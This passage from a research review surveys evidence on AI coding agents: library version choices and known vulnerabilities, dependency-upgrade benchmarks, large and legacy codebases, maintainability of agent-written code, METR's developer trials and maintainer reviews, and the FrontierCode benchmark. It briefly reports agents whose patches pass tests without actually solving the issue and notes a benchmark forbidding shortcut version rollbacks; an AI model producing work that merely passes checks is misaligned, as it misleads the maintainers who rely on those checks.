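Running the code also doesn't prove that it is correct. Before GPT-4.1 saw any error messages, it passed the visible test on 49.1 percent of the problems and the hidden tests on 48.5 percent. After one round of corrections, those rates rose to 76.8 and 63.4 percent. Many of the corrections therefore passed the visible test but not the hidden ones, and the gap between the two rates widened for every model. Ashik and colleagues counted any answer that ran as successful, even if its result was wrong. Deprecated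 calls and silent changes also go undetected unless a test checks for them.

### The versions that models choose

Agents sometimes add a new library to a project and have to choose a version. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and recorded the library versions in their answers. How often the models specified a version depended heavily on the format requested. GPT-5.4 specified one for 95 percent of libraries when prompted to put it in a comment beside each import, but for only 6 percent when prompted to write a separate requirements file.

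For each model, the median version was released between 9 and 31 months before the model's training data ended. About 11 percent of the versions that the models wrote in comments didn't exist. For example, several models specified version 4.8.0 of the image library `opencv-python`, whose real version numbers have four parts, such as 4.8.0.74.

Old versions also caused conflicts with Python itself. Python 3.12 removed `distutils`, a module that many older libraries need for installation. The library versions DeepSeek-V3.2 chose passed an installation and type check on 91 percent of a second set of tasks under Python 3.10, but on only 34 percent under Python 3.12. To confirm that the versions caused the failures, Wang and colleagues kept the generated code and tried versions up to three releases older or newer. This fixed the installation in 17 to 55 percent of the tested cases, depending on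 the model.

An agent that runs the installation would see these errors and could repair them, but it would see nothing wrong with a version that installs and has a known security flaw. For example, version 41.0.3 of the `cryptography` library works normally but has seven publicly recorded flaws. Across the ten models, 36.7 to 55.7 percent of answers included at least one vulnerable version, and most of those versions had flaws rated high or critical. For each model, at least 72 percent of the flaws were public before its training cutoff.

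These rates probably overstate how often models choose badly. Wang and colleagues tested only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, and when a model gave no version, they counted the newest release as of February 2026 as its choice. That rule is probably why Django 6.0.1 tops the list of vulnerable versions, although it is newer than nearly all the models' training data. The rule should have little effect on GPT-5.4, which named a version almost every time and had a rate of 46.2 percent. A recorded flaw may also be harmless if the program never uses the faulty part of the library.

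Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions barely helped. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 46.2 to 44.0 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 50.5 to 54.8. Giving them a list of the safest version of each library cut the rates to 10.9 and 15.0 percent. The list also prevented many installation failures. On the second set of tasks, Sonnet 4.6's code passed its tests 45.9 percent of the time with the list and 7.3 percent without it. GPT-5.4 did not improve on those tasks because most of the versions it chose already installed. Adding documentation to the list made little further difference. A project can get the same benefit by using a vulnerability scanner, rather than the model, to determine which versions are acceptable.

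Replacing a vulnerable version can require changes to the project's code. For 95 percent of the vulnerable versions in the study, every release with the same major version number (the first part, such as the 2 in 2.31.0) had a known flaw. Any release without a known flaw had a different major version number, and maintainers usually reserve changes that break existing code for new major versions.

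### Upgrades in JavaScript, Java, Go and Rust

Bots such as Dependabot and Renovate automatically raise version numbers and open pull requests, but they don't repair code that the new version breaks. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do the repair. Its benchmark, DepBench, has 203 upgrades from real projects: 68 in JavaScript's npm ecosystem, 65 in Java with the build tool Maven, 40 in Go, 20 in Rust and 10 in Python.

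They began with 4,660 upgrades that a bot had proposed and a person had to finish. They split each one into the version change, the repair and the tests, and kept it only if it met four conditions:

- The original project passes its checks.
- With the version change and the new tests, but no repair, it fails.
- With the repair as well, it passes.
- With the repair and the new tests, but no version change, it fails.

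The last condition stops an agent from passing without doing the upgrade. One typical task moves a JavaScript project from version 8 to 10 of `glob`, a library that finds files by pattern. The old code imports the whole library and calls `glob.sync`. Version 10 no longer allows that import, so the agent has to import `globSync` by name and change every call.

The agents had an hour per task and could install packages, run code and read migration guides. They couldn't see the project's own pull request. The table shows the share of upgrades that each combination of model and harness completed in one attempt.

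| Model | Copilot CLI | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.3% | 48.8% | 34.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | – | 41.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.1% | – | 28.1% | 26.1% |

The best agents failed half of the tasks, which are hard by design, since each is an upgrade where a person had to step in. The harness made a difference of almost 15 points for GPT-5.5 but little for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

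Agents often updated some of the affected files and missed others. Luo and colleagues wrote short instructions telling the agent to read the migration guide, search the whole project for affected code and test the result. With GPT-5.5, these instructions raised the number of completed upgrades by 15.0 percent in Copilot CLI, from 100 to about 115, and by 6.1 percent in Codex, from 99 to about 105.

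Luo and colleagues found large differences between ecosystems, but some have too few tasks to rank. If an agent solved half of the ten Python tasks, its true success rate could be from 24 to 76 percent. If it solved half of the 20 Rust tasks, the range would be 30 to 70 percent.

Some library upgrades need more mechanical repairs than others. *DepRepair* (2026) counts 27 breaking changes that only rename something, 23 that move an import, 25 that combine several changes, and 20 that require a different way of using the library. A program with fixed rules can handle many of the renames and moved imports. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026) combines agents with fixed rules for Java. An agent works out the repair in one project and writes it as a rule, which other projects with the same problem can apply without an agent.

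Upgrading the language itself raises similar problems. In *MigrationBench* (2025), agents move whole projects from Java 8 to Java 17, with the libraries already raised to versions that support it. The instructions forbid agents to restore the old library versions, which would be an easy way to make a project compile. The benchmark scores each migration on whether the project compiles and, more strictly, on whether it also passes its tests. A project with few tests can still pass while behaving differently. Luo and colleagues cite a September 2026 report from Spotify that an automated upgrade passed its safety checks and then failed in production, affecting users.

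Most of the detailed evidence on versions is about Python, and LibEvoBench covers only three Python scientific libraries. It is unclear whether models mix up versions as badly in Java, Rust or C#. Compilers for those languages reject a missing function before the program runs, so agents may depend less on what the model learned in training. DepBench shows that these compiler checks aren't enough for agents to complete most hard upgrades. Ashik and colleagues cite a Rust study in which retrieved documentation raised success on unfamiliar functions by up to 13.5 percent, so documentation probably helps there too. DepBench doesn't include C or C++, and many projects in those languages have no package manager file for a bot to update. Upgrades may be hardest for agents in those projects, but these studies don't measure that.

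## Large, old and untidy code

Developers tend to call code "legacy" if it is large, old, badly structured or written in a language that few people still use. Many systems are all of these, which makes it hard to tell why an agent fails. Researchers have partly separated the effects of size and structure. They have hardly studied age on its own, and most of their work on rare languages uses small exercises.

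### Finding the right code in a large project

An agent can't read all of a large project. The codebases in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines. At about ten tokens per line, that is more than four times what a one-million-token context window can hold. The agent therefore has to search for the relevant code, and it may never see a function that its change will break.

*Inside the Scaffold* compares how 13 coding agents search code. Eight of them, including Codex, OpenHands and SWE-agent, give the model keyword search and let it choose the words. Aider first analyses the whole project and ranks its parts with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. Keyword search needs no preparation, but the model has to guess a word that occurs in the code. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), which tests the choice of files separately from the fix, found that no search method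 was best for every task and every amount of context.

Most studies measure the size of the change rather than the size of the project, so the effect of project size on success rates is hard to estimate. In September 2025, Deng and colleagues found that resolve rates on SWE-bench Pro fell sharply as the developers' fix touched more files. When the fix touched ten or more files, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 solved over 10 percent of the tasks, while open models solved almost none. These rates are rough because only 20 to 30 tasks have fixes that wide. A model that solved 3 of 25 would score 12 percent, with a Wilson interval of 4 to 30 percent. The runs also had limits of 50 turns and $2, which probably lowered success rates most on wide fixes.

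Some failures on SWE-bench Pro seem to come from the size of the codebase. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failed runs by cause. About a third of Claude Sonnet 4's failures came from running out of context, and almost a fifth from reading file after file without starting on a fix. But running out of context caused only 7 percent of Opus 4.1's failures and 2 percent of GPT-5's, so even in 2025 this problem depended heavily on the model.

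Wide changes are also harder because every part has to be right. *WideSWE* (2026) tests changes that span several repositories, and counts a task as solved only if every affected repository passes all its tests. In one comparison, agents solved between 32 and 45 percent of the tasks, depending on the set-up and on whether the task was a bug fix or a new feature. If an agent had an 80 percent chance of getting each repository right, independently of the others, it would get all three right in a three-repository task only 51 percent of the time, even if working across repositories made none of them harder to change.

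*RepoMod-Bench* (2026), in which agents rewrite whole projects in another language, reports the steepest drop in success as projects grow. Four combinations of model and harness passed an average of 91.3 percent of the tests on projects under 10,000 lines and 15.3 percent on projects over 50,000 lines. Larger projects also require more rewriting, so the result doesn't show how much harder a 30-line fix becomes in a larger codebase.

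Code review provides some evidence on ordinary changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories. A program checked whether each comment named existing code outside the change, such as a function that the agent should have used. About 6.5 percent did. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, so if the share were 6.5 percent in a project with 300 files, it would be about 8.6 percent in one with 3,000.

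A bigger project also contains more names, so more comments match one of them by accident. Farrag estimated the accidental matches at each size and found that they didn't account for the increase. People's pull requests in the same repositories showed a similar pattern. Both agents and people therefore seem to need more knowledge of distant code in larger projects, at least up to about 3,000 files. Above that, the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

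### The same program, clean and untidy

To test whether untidy code makes agents worse, researchers need two versions of a program that differ only in tidiness. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six such pairs, three mainly in Java and three mainly in Python, for *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* They measured cleanliness by the number of rule violations that SonarQube, a code checker, found. Both work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube and benefits if clean code turns out to help agents.

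For three pairs, an agent made a clean codebase worse by copying logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into larger ones. For the other three, an agent cleaned up an untidy codebase. The tests had to keep passing. In one pair, the Java library commons-bcel, the cleaner version had 12.6 violations per thousand lines and the untidier version had 49.5. Three of the codebases were private, so the model could not have seen them in training.

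Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on the cleaner code and ten times on the untidy code, 660 runs in total. The task descriptions named no files or functions, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. The pass rate here is the average share of a task's hidden tests that passed, so a partly correct solution gets partial credit. It was 91.3 percent on the cleaner code and 92.1 percent on the untidy code.

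The differences in effort were larger. Trivedi and Schmitt averaged each measure over the runs of a task, added up the task averages for each version, and calculated

change = (clean total − untidy total) / untidy total.

The table shows the results by type of task. The control tasks involve only code that is the same in both versions.

| Tasks | Number | Pass rate | Input tokens | Returns to files already edited |
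|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanning several modules | 14 | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −50.8% |
| In one very complex function or class | 13 | +0.1 points | +1.8% | −20.2% |
| Control | 6 | 0.0 points | +3.8% | −75.0% |
| All | 33 | −0.9 points | −7.1% | −33.8% |

On cleaner code, the agent used fewer tokens and returned less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret these returns as a sign that the agent is unsure of its edits. The 75 percent drop on the control tasks means little, because it comes from three extra readings on one task.

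Cleaning up code doesn't always save tokens. In commons-bcel, the untidy version handled every type of instruction in two functions of several hundred lines each. The cleanup replaced them with short functions that call about ten named helpers each. The agent could then search for the right helper, and one task took 35 percent fewer input tokens. In Genie, a Java program that launches computing jobs, the cleanup added helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged. One task took 8 percent more input tokens on the cleaned-up version.

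The overall 7.1 percent reduction in input tokens is small compared with the noise. Among ten runs of the same task on the same code, the highest input token count was typically 2.5 times the lowest. Even the control tasks differed by 3.8 percent. On the other 27 tasks, the cleaner version used fewer tokens 16 times, and a fair coin would come up heads at least 16 times in 27 tosses about 22 percent of the time. The drop in returns to edited files is more convincing because it appeared in all six codebases.

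The equal pass rates don't show whether untidy code causes failures. Sonnet 4.6 passed more than 90 percent of the tests on both versions, so clean code could raise the pass rate only slightly. Trivedi and Schmitt also didn't check whether the agent broke existing tests. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed too often to give usable measurements of effort.

Poor names may do more harm than the violations that SonarQube counts. Trivedi and Schmitt cite a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o's accuracy at summarising what code does fell from 87.3 to 58.7 percent when uninformative names replaced the original ones. The model had no tools and only one attempt, whereas an agent can run the code to see what it does. But an agent that relies on keyword search also depends on good names to find the code.

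### Building on an agent's own changes

If agents leave untidy or faulty code behind, the next agent has to work with it. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* compares how an agent does a task on top of its own earlier changes with how it does the same task on top of the developers' changes. The 1,996 comparisons come from 100 sequences of three successive changes in 50 Python projects. Five agent systems were tested, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

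The benchmark's task resolution rate, the share of changes that pass the hidden tests for the new task, was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents built on their own work. The event resolve rate, which also requires every test from the earlier tasks to pass, fell by 14.0 points, from 33.6 to 19.6 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain either drop. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

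In 68 percent of the pairs, the agent's own code already failed some earlier tests before the new task began. Only 1.9 percent of those runs ended with all tests passing, compared with 23.7 percent when the agent started from the developers' code. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because an inherited failure counts against the new run unless the agent repairs it, and the agent never sees the tests. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often in these cases. In a Python library that reads lists of code changes, the agent split its input into lines incorrectly on the first task, then reused the faulty logic on the second task and failed that too.

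In the other 647 pairs, the agent's earlier code passed all the earlier tests, and the agent did about as well on its own code (56.6 percent) as on the developers' (54.3 percent). A project that rejects changes with failing tests would therefore avoid some of the drop in success, but only where tests exist. For 108 of the 300 tasks, the researchers had to write the tests because the developers' tests did not check the change.

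*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that agent-written code was harder for agents to fix later, even when it passed the tests. The researchers took tasks from four benchmarks and deleted the bodies of functions connected with each fix. An agent rewrote the functions, and the researchers kept its version only if it passed the existing tests and still contained the original bug. The same model then tried to fix the bug, once starting from the agent's version and once from the developers'. The researchers measured the usual resolve rate for this second step.

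The table shows how much the resolve rate changed, in percentage points, when the model built on agent code instead of human code.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (new features) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

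Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but some of these differences are only one or two tasks. The FeatBench comparison has only 16 tasks, so GPT-5's 12.5-point drop is two tasks. The SWE-bench Multilingual scores are consistent with a sample of 32 tasks, where one task is 3.1 points. The drops on SWE-bench Pro are better evidence, because that comparison seems to have about 260 tasks. Its fixes also change more files, averaging 5.2 in this sample compared with 1.2 in SWE-bench Verified.

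Patel and colleagues then looked for features of the code that predicted which version would lead to success. Common measures of the rewritten functions' complexity and length were not predictive, but changes to input checks or error handling were. Suppose the original `to_cents` in the invoicing program raises an error when an amount is missing, and the agent's version returns zero instead. If no test covers a missing amount, both versions pass, and the difference may matter only when a later fix relies on the error. When only one version led to success, changes of this kind multiplied the odds that it was the human version by 1.83, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

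The two studies disagree about agent code that passes its tests, and their designs may explain why. Patel and colleagues had the agent rewrite code near where the next fix had to go, in large, well-known projects, and used models from 2025 and early 2026. The October study used newer models and much smaller projects, with a median of 1,744 lines. The subset in which it found no harm also contains only the agents' successful work. Code that passes its tests may therefore do little harm in a small project but cause more trouble in a large one, where more of the program depends on behaviour that nobody tested.

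### Old projects and experienced developers

Age is the least studied of the properties that people associate with legacy code. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) modeled how long agents' pull requests stayed open in 392 repositories. After adjusting for the codebase's age and size and other features of the project and the change, 39 percent of the remaining variation in waiting time was between repositories rather than between pull requests in the same repository. Other differences between projects therefore matter a great deal, though waiting time does not measure whether the code was correct.

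An old system can also depend on its mistakes. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) describes "broken-as-usual" behaviour in systems written in COBOL, a business language that many banks and insurers still use. This behaviour contradicts the original specification but has become part of the system over the years. For example, if customers have built their bookkeeping around an invoicing program's incorrect rounding, an agent that corrects the rounding will break that bookkeeping. Tests may not catch this, because such systems often have test data for only a few common situations.

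Benchmarks such as *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2026) test agents on migrating Java projects. They measure how well agents modernise old code, but not how well agents maintain code that has to stay old.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment on mature projects, and it measured people working with AI. The randomised trial, run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covered 16 developers and 246 real tasks that took about two hours on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years, or 59 percent of its lifetime, which suggests the projects were roughly eight or nine years old.

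Each developer listed tasks in advance and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. The time included any changes that reviewers asked for.

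S was 0.19, meaning that tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39 percent, and machine learning experts 38 percent.

METR's trial doesn't prove that the projects' size or age caused the slowdown, because it included no small or new projects for comparison. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes, including the projects' size and quality standards. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or unclear evidence on the other ten. In an earlier experiment, developers built a simple web server in JavaScript 56 percent faster with AI. The task, tools and people all differed from those in METR's trial, so the comparison only suggests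 that mature code is harder. The slowdown was also measured in early 2025, and current models are far stronger.

METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, which started in August 2025 and covered 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new developers took 4 percent less time (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include no effect. The new developers also worked on a more diverse set of projects, some of them smaller and less mature, so their result is weaker evidence about mature code.

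METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours either way and one task of that kind. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a saving of 47 percent. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the experiment will show no saving.

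METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some participants ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. Others didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI. METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before.

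### COBOL, ABAP and Fortran

Companies keep most of their COBOL code private, so models have seen little of it. Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026, *COBOL-Coder*) found 40,829 distinct COBOL files on GitHub after cleaning. Only 31,492 of these files compiled, even after GPT-4o repaired errors, and they contained about 38 million tokens. StarCoder2, a general code model, was trained on more than three trillion tokens.

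Dau and colleagues tested models on COBOLEval, a COBOL version of a well-known set of short programming exercises. GPT-4o's programs compiled 41.8 percent of the time and were correct 16.4 percent of the time. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained further on COBOL reached 74.0 and 49.3 percent, but it solved only 4.4 percent of a second, harder set of exercises. The smaller model was far better at reading COBOL than at writing it, correctly translating 83.9 percent of programs from COBOL to Java but only 34.9 percent from Java to COBOL.

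Companies use the ABAP language to adapt business software from SAP. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 180 small tasks in August and September 2025. Sixteen of the tasks involved database tables, as much real SAP work does. After a failed attempt, the model received the error message and could try again, up to five times.

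GPT-5 solved 19.3 percent of the tasks on the first attempt and 77.1 percent after five rounds of feedback. Most of its failures were syntax errors, which the SAP system reports directly. This matches the results in OCaml, where agents made up for unfamiliarity with the language by reading the compiler's messages. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 usually solved a given task either almost every time or almost never, so feedback didn't help with every task.

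The evidence for Fortran comes mainly from migration projects. In *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization*, Shen, Sosonkina and colleagues (2026) used agents to convert part of GAMESS, a 48-year-old chemistry program, from Fortran 77 to Fortran 2008. They describe each step as routine and the volume of code as the obstacle. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes a port of 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++. A case study of one successful project can't show how often agents fix ordinary Fortran bugs.

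The COBOL and ABAP exercises don't show this for their languages either, because they are short programs without a codebase around them. The only broad tests of agents on legacy code in this report come from companies that sell coding agents. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, April 2026), written for the company Factory, tested 12 combinations of model and harness on tasks in COBOL, Java 7, Fortran and other languages. These combinations solved between 16.9 and 42.5 percent of the tasks. In COBOL, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 34.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 18.1 percent. Cosine's smaller test, *Benchmarking Specialist Programming Languages*, has about 200 tasks in four languages, and no model solved half of them. Both companies chose their own tasks, and Factory also reports that its own agent beat its competitors'.

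Factory's explanation for the poor COBOL results is plausible and worth testing independently. A Java program often stops with an error message that shows where it went wrong, while a COBOL program may continue with a wrong number. For example, a COBOL amount field with two decimal places stores 30.015 as 30.01 unless the programmer specifies rounding. In one of Factory's payroll tasks, the agent calculated a health deduction as $275 instead of $125. The program still passed 24 of its 29 tests, and the agent moved on. If this is typical, a stronger model may not be enough, and agents working on COBOL will need better tests.

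Better benchmarks would require realistic code, which companies rarely publish. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) argues that researchers can't rigorously test AI on COBOL without a collection of code that resembles production systems. As a substitute, it proposes having agents write COBOL programs and then degrade them step by step.

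## Project conventions and what maintainers accept

Maintainers may reject an agent's change that works correctly if it breaks the project's conventions. These include how to name things, where a new file belongs, which existing helper functions to use, how to write tests, and how much one change may touch. A contributor guide may list some of them, and a linter (a program that checks code against formatting and style rules) can enforce a few. Maintainers apply the rest from memory when they review a pull request.

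Tests seldom check conventions, because a test runs the code and compares the result with an expected value. Suppose the agent in the invoicing example had never found `to_cents` and had written an equivalent function, `round_half_up`. The total would be 90.05 and every test would pass. But the project would have two rounding functions, and a developer who changed one could easily forget the other.

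An agent did something similar in stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library. It had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting visible characters, which is tricky because one emoji can consist of several codes. The developers' version calls an existing function to count the characters. The agent wrote its own counting function and added three input checks that the developers' version lacks.

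### An early review of 18 tasks

The stdlib-js example comes from METR's August 2025 *Research Update*. METR took 18 tasks from its productivity trial, 15 from stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing library. The original developers had averaged 1.3 hours per task. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple harness passed the developers' tests in 38 percent of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points.

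METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's pull requests and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work. The table shows the share of pull requests with each kind of problem.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
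| Formatting, linting or types | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Except for problems with core functionality, the problems were about as common in pull requests that passed the tests as in those that failed. This is weak evidence because only four pull requests passed, but it fits the idea that tests and conventions cover different things. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing pull request mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task.

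The time estimates are rough, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, so the same pull requests might have done better in a small company's codebase.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the test runner pytest. They reviewed solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers worked on GitHub and didn't know whether a person or an agent had written a change.

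Maintainers read 296 agent patches. By METR's counts, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR included the failing patches to check whether the tests reject good work. Maintainers accepted a patch that had failed the tests on only one of 27 issues, so METR counted all other failing patches as rejected without having them reviewed.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and accepted only 68 percent of them, although the projects had merged all 47. They rated about 85 percent of the human fixes as at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable, so many of these rejections seem to concern final details on which maintainers differ. METR treats 68 percent as the best score that a patch writer could expect from these reviewers, and divides by it:

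adjusted merge rate = share of agent patches accepted / share of human patches accepted.

If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted merge rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50 percent.

The adjusted merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. METR's counts imply that the five models passed the tests on about 56 percent of tasks, so the adjusted merge rate was about 32 percent. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points and the merge rate was about 21 percent.

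The adjustment depends on an assumption about the reviewers. Let *q* be the share of agent patches that are as good as the human fixes, and *r* the share of worse patches that maintainers accept anyway. The observed merge rate is then

0.68*q* + *r*(1 − *q*).

If *r* is zero, an observed rate of 34 percent gives *q* = 50 percent, which is METR's figure. If maintainers accept one in ten of the worse patches (*r* = 10 percent), *q* falls to 41 percent, so the adjustment may overstate the agents' performance.

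The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from 47 patches, of which 32 were accepted. The Wilson interval for that acceptance rate runs from 54 to 80 percent, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted score in the 34 percent example could therefore be anywhere from 43 to 63 percent. Even with a baseline of 54 percent, the average merge rate would be only about 39 percent, well below the average test score of 56 percent.

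### Why maintainers said no

For each rejection, the maintainers gave one main reason: the patch didn't solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Low quality includes verbose code and code that ignores the project's standards.

The mix of reasons maintainers gave for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without solving the issue. Maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 improved mainly on patches that would earlier have failed the tests, which now passed them but were rejected for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality.

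GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced nearly the same number of patches that passed the tests (61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore leave maintainers with different amounts of cleanup.

Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, which would mean that benchmarks overstate progress as well as ability. METR considers this result shaky. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time, and it reverses in scikit-learn. The evidence that test scores are higher than merge rates is much stronger, and this gap appears in all three projects.

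In some ways, the study made review harder for agents than it would be in practice. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

Patches were easier to accept because the maintainers ignored missing tests and METR removed leftover debugging files before review. The maintainers worked without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, and some may have recognised the old human fixes. Their decisions were hypothetical, unlike those in live projects.

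The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and the tasks were small, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines. The study therefore shows that test results and maintainers' judgments of agents' work differed in 2025, but not how often they differ for current models.

### Grading like a maintainer

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark intended to automate the maintainer's judgement. It comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The first version, from June 2026, has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

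The criteria combine several kinds of check:

| What the check covers | How it works |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Hidden tests run on the agent's code. On open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the names the agent chose. |
| Existing behaviour and formatting | The project's own commands, such as its build and linter, must succeed. |
| The agent's own tests | They run on the old code, where they have to fail. |
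| Scope | The change must stay within limits on files and lines, and sometimes within a particular function. |
| Code quality | A language model compares the change with a written standard. |

Adapting the tests deals with the problem of tests that require names the issue never mentions, which made OpenAI's engineers distrust parts of SWE-bench Verified. Running the agent's tests on the old code catches empty tests, since a test that passes before the fix can't be testing the fix.

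The maintainer marks a criterion as a blocker if a reviewer would refuse to merge a change that fails it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

In one task, the agent has to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, to the C++ tool jsonschema and use it for every warning in the project. The function prints warnings to the error output with a standard prefix. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently printed the first line with `LOG_WARNING` and wrote the rest directly to the error output.

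The change fails a blocker, even though the user would see exactly the same text and no test of the current behaviour could catch the problem. If a maintainer later made `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there, and the rest would still appear on the screen.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released on 27 October 2026, keeps most of this method and raises the standard. It draws on 55 percent more repositories and has 43 percent more blockers. The reference solutions change 89 percent more lines on average than those in version 1.1.

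It also puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning whether an agent meets requirements it should be able to infer from the prompt and the code. If an issue reports a rounding error on invoices and the refund code has the same error, a thorough agent fixes both.

Cognition's eight listed models scored between 43.9 and 54.6 percent on version 1.1. On version 2.0, their scores range from 17.7 percent for Kimi K3 to 45.5 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-6 Astra second at 42.8 percent. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon were about seven points behind Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 and are 17 and 19 points behind, respectively, on version 2.0. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

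A score of 49.1 percent doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1 percent of the changes. For *N* tasks, the score is

(1/*N*) · Σ *b*·*w*,

where *b* is 1 if the change clears every blocker and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the weighted share of criteria that it meets. Since *w* is never more than 1, the share of changes that clear all blockers must be at least as high as the score. If those changes met 85 percent of the weighted criteria on average, a score of 49.1 percent would correspond to 58 percent of changes without a blocking fault.

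The standard may also be stricter than the one projects apply to real changes. In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits found subtle errors in the merged code, including a security flaw in one case. METR's maintainers also rejected a third of the human fixes, so a careful reviewer can find fault with much of what projects accept.

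Cognition sells a coding agent and doesn't plan to publish the tasks. Secrecy keeps the answers out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description of the previous version by the independent research group Epoch AI, notes that the models ran in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. The scores therefore compare combinations of model and harness.

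### Context files

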